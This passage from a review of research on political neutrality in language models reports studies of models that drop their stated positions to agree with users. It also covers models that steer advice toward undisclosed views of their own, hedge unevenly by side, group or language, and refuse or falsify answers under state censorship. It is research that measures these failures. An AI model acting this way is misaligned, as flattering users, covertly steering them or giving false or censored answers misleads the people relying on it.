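| Model | Sycophantic: direct | Sycophantic: argument | Holds a position: direct | Holds a position: argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 50% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32% | 24% | 55% | 61% |
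| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 32% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 21% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% | 21% | 11% |

Six of the topics are scientific questions with a settled answer, so holding a position is not always a sign of political opinion. Some assistants gave way when presented with arguments, even on vaccines, climate change and evolution.

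### How long neutrality lasts

The main results use only the fifth reply. Nogueira and colleagues also had the judge classify every earlier reply in a sample of 300 conversations. The judge gave the same verdict on all five replies in only 31.5 percent of the 289 conversations with complete data. The most common changes were from neutral to either agreement or disagreement.

When an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, the assistants had taken a side in 96 percent of cases by the fourth turn. When the undecided user discussed the topic without asking for an opinion, the assistants took a side in only 8 percent of cases on the first turn. That figure caught up only on the fifth turn, after the user had pressed them to say which side had the stronger evidence. Under OpenAI's rules, an order to pick a side probably lifts the default of withholding opinions, so in some cases the assistants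 may have been following instructions rather than failing to stay neutral.

When users had a side, the assistants agreed with them in 22 percent of first replies if the users asked direct questions and 41 percent if they argued. By the fifth turn, the figures were 71 and 78 percent. More than half of the first replies to users who argued didn't agree with them, although the paper describes sycophancy under argument as instant.

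### A hidden lean or agreement with the user

Suppose an assistant starts neutral but endorses legal abortion after five turns with a supporter. The supporter's persistence may have overcome a rule that was hiding the assistant's lean, or the assistant may just be agreeing with the user. A conversation with an opponent of legal abortion distinguishes the two. An assistant with a strong lean should still favour legal abortion, or at least stay neutral, while a sycophantic one will oppose it. On euthanasia, online betting and veganism, nearly all the large models sided with whichever user they were talking to, even when questioned directly.

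A follow-up experiment by Nogueira and colleagues gives firmer evidence about assistants that start out neutral. They took all 55 combinations of assistant and topic in which the assistant was still neutral after five turns of discussion with an undecided user, then tested each with a supporter and an opponent, in 110 conversations. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, the assistant adopted the user's side in 92 of them. The other 18 conversations can involve at most 18 combinations, so the assistant sided with both users in at least 37 of the 55, or two-thirds. In those cases the pressure produced agreement rather than revealing a lean.

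Such lasting neutrality was rare. In 438 of the 494 combinations, the assistant had taken a side by the end of its discussion with the undecided user. In a sample of 200 of these, a user who argued the other side reversed the assistant's verdict 71 percent of the time. Most assistants thus had a default position that they would abandon when a user argued against it. The sycophant label doesn't reflect these defaults because it isn't based on what the assistant told the undecided user.

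The classification can also miss a lean hidden by an output policy. Suppose an assistant endorses a claim when the user supports it but stays neutral when the user opposes it or is undecided. The assistant gives way to only one side, as a cautious model with a lean might, but it would be labeled "inconsistent". Under direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro received that label on 45 percent of topics and Llama 4 Maverick on 37 percent. It would be useful to know how many of those cases were one-sided, and in which direction.

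A model may also change its answer because the user's argument is good. To separate persuasion from deference, *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Models accepted a competing answer more often when a user raised it as a challenge in conversation than when they judged the competing answers as a neutral evaluator. A casual, confident objection sometimes worked better than detailed reasoning. Models therefore change their answers at least partly out of deference, and they may well defer more on questions of value, where there is no correct answer to hold them back.

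### When models give way to one side more than the other

A model can have both sycophancy and a political lean, in which case it should agree with both sides under pressure but more readily with one. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Qwen models and one Llama model. Simulated users with different politics defended each side of the Political Compass propositions. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching.

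On the first turn, the models accepted 40 percent of arguments for the progressive side and 7 percent for the conservative side. By the fifth turn, these figures had risen to 68 and 27 percent, and the gap had grown from 33 points to about 42. Simply agreeing with whoever is speaking would not produce this gap. The models also accepted a conservative position more often from a left-wing user (37 percent of the time) than from a radical right-wing one (11 percent).

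The gap arises partly because some of the conservative propositions are extreme. Many conservatives would also reject the claim that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to have children, for example. Retraining gives better evidence of a lean. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of one Qwen model on articles about the same subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write. After statistical adjustment, the Wikipedia version accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users', while the Grokipedia version accepted right-wing users' arguments 1.2 points more often. The test debates followed the same design for both versions, so the difference came from the training text rather than from one side having better arguments.

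Refusal rates can also depend on the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models a short biography of the user before each question. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservative users 25.5 percent of the time, liberal users 16.2 percent and users described as politically neutral 11.9 percent. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals. A test that doesn't describe the user would not detect this difference.

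### Labels, arguments and real users

A model that resists a user's stated opinion may still change its answers when told the user's political identity. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items. Some prompts described the user's political type, while others included an opinion but no identity. The models whose answers shifted most with one kind of cue tended to shift least with the other (rank correlation −0.76). On a 20-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B's answers to right-wing and left-wing users differed by 4.6 points when the prompt gave only their identity and by 10.3 when it gave only their opinion. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points with identity alone and by 5.2 points in the opposite direction with opinion alone.

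This qualifies the good result for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same family. Its resistance to argument may not extend to users who simply describe themselves as conservative. However, the prompt told the models they were writing an analysis for the person described, which may have encouraged them to tailor it.

Real users seldom begin by stating their politics, so Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, simulated users who never stated their ideology and only talked as someone who held it might. ChatGPT and Grok still moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Users evidently don't have to state an identity for the models to shift, although simulated partisans may give stronger hints than real ones.

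Simulated conversations are also noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with the same settings, the final verdicts matched 79 percent of the time. If errors were independent, all three verdicts behind a label would repeat only about half the time, though some labels would stay the same even if a verdict changed. Totals across many topics are more reliable than the label for any one topic. The choice of judge also affects how much neutrality a study finds. Grok 4.2 classified 21 percent of a sample of final replies as neutral, compared with 10 to 13 percent for three other judges.

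All of those conversations were in Brazilian Portuguese, and many concerned Brazilian politics, including the presidencies of Lula and Bolsonaro. The assistants' willingness to side with both users might differ on American topics, on which developers have probably trained them more heavily. The broader tendency also appears in the American and British tests. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a separate Brazilian study, conducted at the State University of Campinas, in which all 21 models tested shifted towards the user's ideology.

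*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o was agreeable but still leaned to one side. The researchers recruited 616 people in Britain, about 450 of whom spoke with GPT-4o for around ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model avoided genuinely challenging the speaker in nearly every conversation. Even so, people who talked to a version with no assigned position became more pro-feminist on average. If GPT-4o had only echoed each speaker, it would more likely have hardened the views of both camps.

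## Observations of free-text answers: where models hedge and where they do not

An even-handed model should hedge about equally for both sides of an issue, for every group of people and in every language. Researchers can check this with ordinary writing tasks, which don't force the model to pick a side or involve a simulated partisan. In the audits so far, hedging and refusals have varied with the side, the group and the language. The cause is harder to identify, because a lean is only one of several things that can make hedging uneven.

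### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* tested six models in Swedish in the summer of 2026, shortly before Sweden's parliamentary election. The prompts combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from quizzes that match voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a press release or a policy brief. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the replies into six categories: only supportive of the proposal, mostly supportive, neutral, mostly opposed, only opposed, and refusal.

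The table shows how many proposals had at least half of a model's replies in one category. It includes only prompts that didn't call the proposal a good or bad idea.

| Model | Neutral | Only supportive | Mostly supportive | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0 | 54 |
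| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 48 |

No model gave mostly opposing replies or mostly refusals on any proposal. Refusals made up 0.9 percent of all replies, so "neutral" here nearly always means a finished text that describes the issue or balances the two sides.

The proposals came from both left and right, so "supportive" does not mean left-wing. It may not mean that the model favours the proposal either. One of the researchers' examples of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and the natural reply is a one-sided essay. Grok's 50 supportive majorities could therefore come largely from following the prompts, but GPT seems often to have added the other side even when the request was one-sided.

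Two proposals on gender help to distinguish agreement with the prompt from a political lean, because they point in opposite political directions. One would introduce a third legal gender and the other would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. On a scale from −2 (only opposed) to +2 (only supportive), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second. They wrote in favour of both, which suggests that they mostly followed the wording. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, taking the conservative side each time, so it was not simply agreeing with whatever the prompt proposed. But two proposals can't establish a general lean, and the researchers singled these out because the models differed so much on them.

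Even there, Grok's texts varied widely from task to task. Of its 77 replies on a third legal gender, 12 supported the proposal, 25 were neutral, 37 opposed it and three were refusals. A researcher who requested only one essay could have reported any of these as Grok's position.

GPT was neutral by default, but an instruction could change that. It argued against the proposal in 98 percent of replies when the prompt called it a bad idea, and for it in 83 percent when the prompt called it a good idea. This matches OpenAI's published rules, which let users request a particular viewpoint.

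The type of request may also matter. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 gave no view of its own in 85 percent of its answers on abortion. The same version refused only 0.7 percent of the Swedish writing tasks and often wrote one-sided texts. An output policy that restricts stating opinions but not drafting texts would explain the difference. But nobody has given Grok both kinds of request on the same issues, so the change of topic and language might also explain it.

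The researchers also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The measure is also of little use for a model as neutral as GPT, because constant neutrality puts a model closest to the party with the mildest positions, as it does with opinion-alignment scores. GPT's distances ranged only from 1.52 to 1.78.

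### A neutral point between a model's own two sides

In the Swedish study, another model judged what counts as neutral, but *Clash of Languages* compares a model's neutral text with that model's own arguments for each side. It covers 2,464 combinations of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. A typical request was for a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, "supporting environmental policies". The neutral version replaced "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

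The next step was to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar passages get similar numbers. A simple classifier then learned to separate the ten passages for the position from the ten against it. The researchers applied this classifier to the neutral passages, and for each one it gave a probability p that the passage belonged with the arguments in favour. The score is

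score = 2p − 1

A passage scores close to +1 if it reads just like the model's arguments in favour, close to −1 if it reads like the model's arguments against, and 0 if it is halfway between. If p averages 0.7 over the ten neutral passages, their average score is 0.4. The researchers repeated this with three embedding systems, put the results on a common scale and averaged them to get what they call the model's neutral point for that topic and language. The classifier uses finished text, unlike the probes that measure a model's internal activity.

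This method avoids relying on an American or European idea of the political centre, but a score of 0 isn't necessarily fair. If a model writes a forceful case for immigration and a weak case against it, a balanced article may resemble the weak case more. The neutral point is better for checking whether a model is consistent across languages.

The models were not very consistent. Of the variation that the researchers could attribute to language, topic or model, language accounted for 62 percent, topic for 26 percent and model for 12 percent. No language leaned the same way on every topic. On immigration, neutral text in French was closer to the case for it than the average for all languages (+0.47), and neutral text in English was closer to the case against it (−0.45). On public transport, the largest contrast was between Chinese (+0.81) and Portuguese (−0.42).

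The pattern was similar in models from different companies. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics with a correlation of about 0.61. Developers in five countries are unlikely to have written rules that produce the same differences between French and English. The differences more plausibly come from the training text in each language, much of which the models probably share. A developer can train a model to write neutrally, but what the model treats as neutral may depend on what people write in the language it is using.

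Language explained about five times as much of the variation as model did, but both shares were small, at about 7.4 percent and 1.4 percent of the total. Language, topic and model together explained only 12 percent. The other 88 percent was variation among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic. It hardly changed when the researchers removed randomness from the models' output, so most of it came from differences between the prompts. Rephrasing a request may therefore change the slant of one article more than translating it does.

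Translation could explain part of the language effect, because the researchers used only one translation of the prompts per language. To estimate how much wording matters, they compared synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language. Swapping synonyms moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. A second, independent set of translations would give a better test.

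### Which side gets the caveats

The same study also compared the passages for and against each position, using Anthropic's paired-prompt method. Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs and judged 14.5 percent of them uneven, nearly all in favour of the "for" side. The models hedged passages against a position more than passages for it in all 16 languages, with an overall gap of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They refused only 790 of about 74,000 requests, but refused to argue against a position 2.9 times as often as for one.

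The table shows seven of the 11 models. Each model received 2,240 requests to argue for a position and 2,240 to argue against one.

| Model | Pairs favouring "for" | Pairs favouring "against" | Extra hedging of "against" | Refusals to argue for | Refusals to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 30.2% | 0.6% | 0.88 | 3 | 29 |
| Qwen Plus | 20.4% | 1.3% | 0.60 | 7 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.2% | 1.5% | 0.37 | 12 | 27 |
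| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.5% | 3.7% | 0.36 | 107 | 256 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 9.4% | 0.7% | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini graded its own texts as near-perfect, but the other two graders rated them about as highly in a smaller check. The overall rate of uneven pairs, 14.5 percent, is less certain. Of the 2,419 pairs that all three graders assessed, Gemini rated 14.1 percent as uneven and GPT-5.4 mini only 2.8 percent. The graders agreed much more on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured.

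Part of the hedging gap probably comes from the prompts. The five words for the supportive side were "supporting", "advocating for", "in favor of", "defending" and "promoting". The words for the other side included "questioning", "challenging" and "critical of". An article questioning a policy will naturally be more tentative than one promoting it, whatever the writer thinks. Some of the positions, such as "medical services" and "democratic governance", are also strange to oppose.

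Neither explanation accounts for the differences between topics. The prompts used the same wording for every topic, but only 60 to 75 percent of pairs were even on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82 percent on each of the other 11 topics. All 11 models did worse on those three. The researchers avoid political labels, but in most Western countries the "for" side on all three is the progressive one. This concentration of uneven pairs is reasonable evidence of a progressive lean in drafting, and stronger evidence than the average gap over all topics.

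The Swedish results also suggest that models are not generally reluctant to argue against things, since all six followed instructions to criticise a proposal more reliably than instructions to support one. But the proposals included imprisoning children and deporting immigrants for minor offences, and a model may be readier to oppose these than to oppose "gender equality". Which side a model hedges on seems to depend on what the "for" side supports.

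### Rights that depend on who holds them

Caveats are harder to defend on questions about human rights. Javed and colleagues found that some models hedged more for some groups than for others. They gave each model 4,738 prompts, built from 23 questions about rights and 205 national and ethnic identities. They did not count a reply as hedging if it only explained how a country protects the right in practice.

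| Model | Groups for which it hedged at least once | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 0.015 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7.8% | not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 0.036 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 0.035 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the group named had no effect. Four of the seven models have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

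The evidence is far stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the other three. The results come from a chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all groups and is unreliable when the expected numbers are tiny. Suppose a model hedges eight times, once each for eight of the 205 groups. Each group's expected number is 8/205, or 0.04, and the total is about 197, well short of the roughly 238 needed for significance. One more hedge for any of those eight groups raises the total to about 242, which is significant. Claude Opus 4.1 hedged for about eight groups and had a total of 240.8, so its result could depend on a single reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged for nearly 60 groups and had a total of 452.9, which one or two replies could not explain.

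Javed and colleagues also conclude that a group's identity matters more than whether it is stateless or in conflict. They compare effects using Cramér's V, which here is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of prompts. V exceeded 0.2 for identity and was mostly below 0.1 for the other factors. But with 205 groups, chance alone gives a V of about 0.21, so the comparison doesn't show that identity is the stronger influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro did hedge significantly more about stateless peoples, a category that included Kurds, Uyghurs and Catalans.

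Hedging varied clearly from one right to another. No model hedged on slavery or torture. Models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and most often failed to affirm people's right to return to their country. Answers about property, protest and displacement also contained many caveats. Governments and their opponents argue about these rights in public, often with a particular group in mind, so the models may be imitating how those arguments are made.

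Hedging also varied with the wording of the question. When the question began "Given their history", all seven models hedged more, and in every one the amount of hedging now depended significantly on the group. When the question was whether people should be denied the right, dependence on the group was less common. Associations between particular groups and particular disputes explain the effect of mentioning history better than a rule of neutrality does, because such a rule gives no reason to treat a universal right as more debatable for some groups than for others. This treatment is uneven, but a model could produce it without leaning left or right.

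### Refusals under state rules

A government can also decide what a model refuses. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or incites separatism. Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service to the public.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many concerned people or events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media or Wikipedia. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

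Many of the refused questions have factual answers, so these refusals are not a form of neutrality on contested questions. One, for example, asks about Gao Yu, a journalist whom the Chinese authorities arrested. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

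Several results suggest that the state's rules are a cause. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not just less capable or more cautious in general. Switching from Chinese to English reduced refusals by less than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The version of ChatGLM that refused least came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves causation. ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness, and decades of censorship have removed information from the Chinese text available for training.

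*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a refusal can depart from the model's own assessment. Three models labelled 618 items as non-mobilising, yet refused 127 of them (21 percent). A broad output policy would produce this result, because the topic would trigger a refusal even when the model classed the particular request as harmless. A fourth model, Doubao, did not fit this account, and its restriction seems to affect the labelling itself.

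The stance of models' answers, as well as their refusal rate, varies with the language of the prompt and the model's country of origin. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested two American and two Chinese models on writing tasks about 60 issues in English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, switching from English to Chinese raised DeepSeek-V3's refusals from 0.5 to 3.7 percent and Qwen-3's from 1.7 to 5.3 percent. Purely favourable texts rose much more, from 11 to 30 percent for DeepSeek and from 6 to 30 percent for Qwen. Neutral texts became less common in all four models.

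The Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation, since the share of purely favourable texts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also rose, from 6 to 22 percent. The language of the training text probably influences every model, with an additional effect in those from China. The refusal rates, even for DeepSeek, are far below Pan and Xu's, presumably because the tasks and topics differed. A request for a letter about China's technology policy is less likely to trigger a refusal than a question about a dissident.

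Russian models show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused a very high share of Russian-language questions about political figures, often with what looked like prewritten text. The pattern also appears in models from outside authoritarian states. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin but only 19 percent of those in English.

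### Election questions in 2024

Developers outside China also introduced restrictions before the 2024 elections. Microsoft's Copilot declined many questions about them, but the rate depended on the language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Copilot declined 93 percent of questions asked in English about the European Parliament election and 23 percent of those asked in Greek. For the American election, it declined 96 percent in English and 20 percent in German. This looks more like a safeguard that worked unevenly than a decision about balance.

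*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters viewed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Claude 3 Haiku answered for Trump but refused for Harris. It may have been reacting to an unfamiliar scenario rather than showing partisan bias. Anthropic released the model in March 2024, four months before Harris became a presidential candidate, and the model described the exit-poll questions as "hypothetical" when it refused. The paper suggests that the refusals could depend on the candidate or on features of the prompt.

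Election restrictions continued after 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, refused nearly all of the Swiss referendum questions when it received only a short summary.

### Is neutrality rising?

Anthropic published its paired-prompt results in November 2025, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used the same grading prompts and definitions on newer models in May 2026. Both report refusals separately from opposing perspectives, so their results may seem comparable across the two years.

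| Developer | Refusals, 2025 test | Refusals, 2026 test | Opposing perspectives, 2025 test | Opposing perspectives, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.5) | below 9% | 1% | below 31% | 37% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro) | below 9% | 8% | below 31% | 37% |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1, 4.7) | 5% | 3% | 46% | 42% |
| xAI (Grok 4, Grok 4.3) | near zero | 10% | 34% | 30% |

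In these figures, hedging rose at OpenAI and Google and fell at Anthropic and xAI. The tests shared grading instructions, but differences in the prompts, the grading model or the system prompts can also change the scores, so the figures don't support a trend in either direction.

Comparing tests that allow answers of different lengths can be misleading. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gave mostly left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test, which used 30-word answers. In July and August, an OpenAI model wrote mostly neutral text in the Swedish study, which allowed whole essays. The difference in length is a likelier explanation for the contrast than OpenAI's models becoming far more neutral in about two months.

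A few studies have given the same test to successive models, and the largest change was an early one. According to *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of OpinionQA's survey questions in March 2023 and 22.1 percent in June. GPT-3.5's response rate rose slightly over the same period. An update can therefore greatly change one model's response rate without a similar change in other models. The response rate doesn't distinguish refusals from both-sides answers.

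Timoneda put the same scripted conversations to Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. On abortion, Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberal users but continued to accommodate conservative ones. Grok's average position barely changed when refusals were scored as the midpoint, so an ordinary bias score would not have shown the change. Because Timoneda counts both-sides answers as refusals, the comparison can't show whether Grok switched between the two.

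The clearest series of tests to separate refusals from the content of answers concerns Chinese censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that can read images. The study asked the models to describe politically sensitive pictures, such as the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square, and to introduce named people and events. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account.

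| Model | Refusals | Replies advancing the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Refusals fell overall, but the replies became less neutral. A study that counted only refusals would have reported that Qwen was becoming more open. The models differ in size and design, so the trend may not come from a change in how Alibaba trains them to handle politics. The exact percentages are uncertain because human experts often disagreed about which replies advanced the government's account, and Claude missed more than half of the replies that a majority of the experts said did so. The rubric also counts false balance as advancing that account, so a both-sides answer could fall in the last column.

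No published series seems to track neutrality on contested questions across several developers. Anthropic has reported political-bias results for each of its models since February 2025, but the reports cover only its own releases in detail, and it introduced an automated version of its test in November 2025. Without a common test, rates from different studies can't be combined into a trend, so it is not known whether models in general are becoming more neutral.

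The materials for such a series already exist. The Swedish researchers, like Lim and Röttger, took their writing tasks and reply categories from IssueBench, a collection of templates drawn from real user requests, and both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the replies. The two studies cover different issues and languages, so their results don't form a series either. But a researcher could give one fixed set of these prompts to each new release, and to the older models that are still available, and count refusals and neutral texts separately each time.

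## Experiments on advice: whether an unstated position shapes the reply

People often ask an assistant for help with a decision without asking for its opinion. If the model favours one side without saying so, that could still affect which points the reply raises and how much weight it gives each one. To detect this, researchers need to know which side the model favours before they look at its advice, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests don't establish that first.

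### One question asked in four ways

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. The researchers wrote two opposing answers to every question and asked it in four ways, each time in a new conversation:

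- Forced choice: the model sees both answers and has to come down on one side. Its pick counts as its own side.
- Advocacy: the model sees one answer and has to write the strongest good-faith argument for it, in the first person.
- Hypothetical: the user says "I've been asked the following question", mentions leaning towards one answer, and wants help thinking it through.
- Advice: the user makes the same request but is now the person who has to decide. Instead of asking whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands, the user has just landed and is deciding whether to stand.

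These picks don't look random, although a forced choice can impose a preference on a model that has none, as *Mind the Gap* argues. The researchers asked each forced-choice question six times and balanced the order of the two answers. A model that picked at random would split three to three on about 31 percent of questions, and one that always took the first answer would split evenly on all of them. Only 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question split evenly.

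### Own influence and ask influence

Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged how strongly each reply backed one answer or the other, without knowing which model had written it. The scores run from −4 to +4, and positive numbers favour the side that the model itself picked. Each question then has a pair of scores, one for the reply to a user who leans towards the model's side (the agreeing user) and one for the reply to a user who leans against it (the opposing user). Pradhan and colleagues calculate two measures from the pair:

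own influence = (score for agreeing user + score for opposing user) / 2

ask influence = (score for agreeing user − score for opposing user) / 2

Suppose a model's own side is in favor of lowering the voting age. Its reply to a supporter scores +3 and its reply to an opponent scores −1. Own influence is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and ask influence is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The model mostly follows the user, but both replies are one point closer to its own side than if it only followed the user.

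A model that fully adopts each user's view scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that ignores the user and argues its own side scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0. Grok 4.6 did this in the two replies the paper quotes on cancelling student debt, rejecting cancellation whichever way the user leaned. Two perfectly balanced replies give 0 on both measures.

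In the advocacy framing, ask influence averaged 3.87 across the models, and own influence was close to zero. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength, the skill Anthropic's paired prompts test. In the hypothetical framing, where the user wanted help thinking, every model followed the user less and favoured its own side more. In the advice framing, ask influence fell by about another half point, while own influence hardly changed.

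### The same neutral reply from different causes

The table gives the results for the 50 public policy questions in the hypothetical framing. The first three columns of figures have a maximum of 4, and the last is the share of replies that reached no conclusion.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
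| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly argued for whatever the user already thought, while Grok steered users towards its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer each gave no verdict in about 88 percent of replies. Those replies alone give little reason to treat the two models differently.

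When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the same questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Muse's neutral replies are consistent with an output policy that keeps strong leanings out of its replies, while Sonnet seems to have far fewer such leanings.

The 73 and 4 percent exaggerate the gap between the models, since both figures depend on the cutoff for "strong". The average strength of a forced choice was 3.03 for Muse and 1.96 for Sonnet, so Sonnet did moderately favour a side. Its picks weren't random either, since at least 48 of its 50 policy questions remained after the researchers dropped those with no clear pick, and random picks would have left about 34.

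Sonnet may have mild views on policy, or the training that makes it hedge in conversation may also make it hedge when forced to choose. The score measures how firmly the written answer backs a side, so a strong preference expressed in cautious words would score like a weak one.

Muse's strong preferences had no detectable effect on its policy replies (95 percent interval −0.13 to 0.23), while Sonnet's weaker preferences produced a small but detectable tilt (0.14 to 0.47). A model can evidently keep a strong forced-choice preference out of its advice, at least on questions like these. Barmettler similarly found that a model's position on the Swiss questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda (correlation −0.25), although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

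The models' replies favored their own positions least on policy questions and most on moral dilemmas. Pradhan and colleagues write that this effect was more than four times as strong on moral questions as on policy for every model. That can't be true of Grok, because four times its policy score of 1.52 is about 6, and the scale's maximum is 4.

### Whether the reply mentions a view

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each reply for one-sided criticism and for any statement of the replying model's own view. Across all five subject areas, 31 percent of the hypothetical replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly. Of those, 85 percent did not mention that the model had a view of its own. Sonnet mentioned one in 42 percent of its critical replies, and no other model did so in more than 9 percent.

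The models criticised the user's position in 46 percent of replies when the user leaned against the model's own side, and in 16 percent when the user agreed with it. Someone who asks for help thinking a question through may well want criticism, but a model playing devil's advocate would criticise both groups of users about equally.

The choice of questions may explain part of that gap. One moral dilemma asks whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information that was obtained in secret. Sonnet argued firmly against using it whichever way the user leaned, as most people probably would. If the model's side is better supported, users on the other side deserve more criticism. This explanation is weaker for policy questions such as cancelling student debt, but the 46 and 16 percent figures combine all subjects.

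The 85 percent also includes open disagreement. Grok reached a verdict in nearly every reply, and its answers on student debt opened with "No". A user can see that Grok disagrees, but these replies count as undisclosed because Grok presents its verdict as the answer rather than as its opinion.

A tilt is harder to notice in a reply that sounds balanced. Two users held opposite views on whether it is acceptable to ask friends how much rent they pay. Sonnet told each of them that it would test their view rather than just confirm it. Both replies favoured asking, scoring +2.0 for the user who thought it unacceptable and +1.5 for the user who thought it acceptable. Own influence for this pair is 1.75 and ask influence is −0.25, so the user who disagreed with the model got the stronger push.

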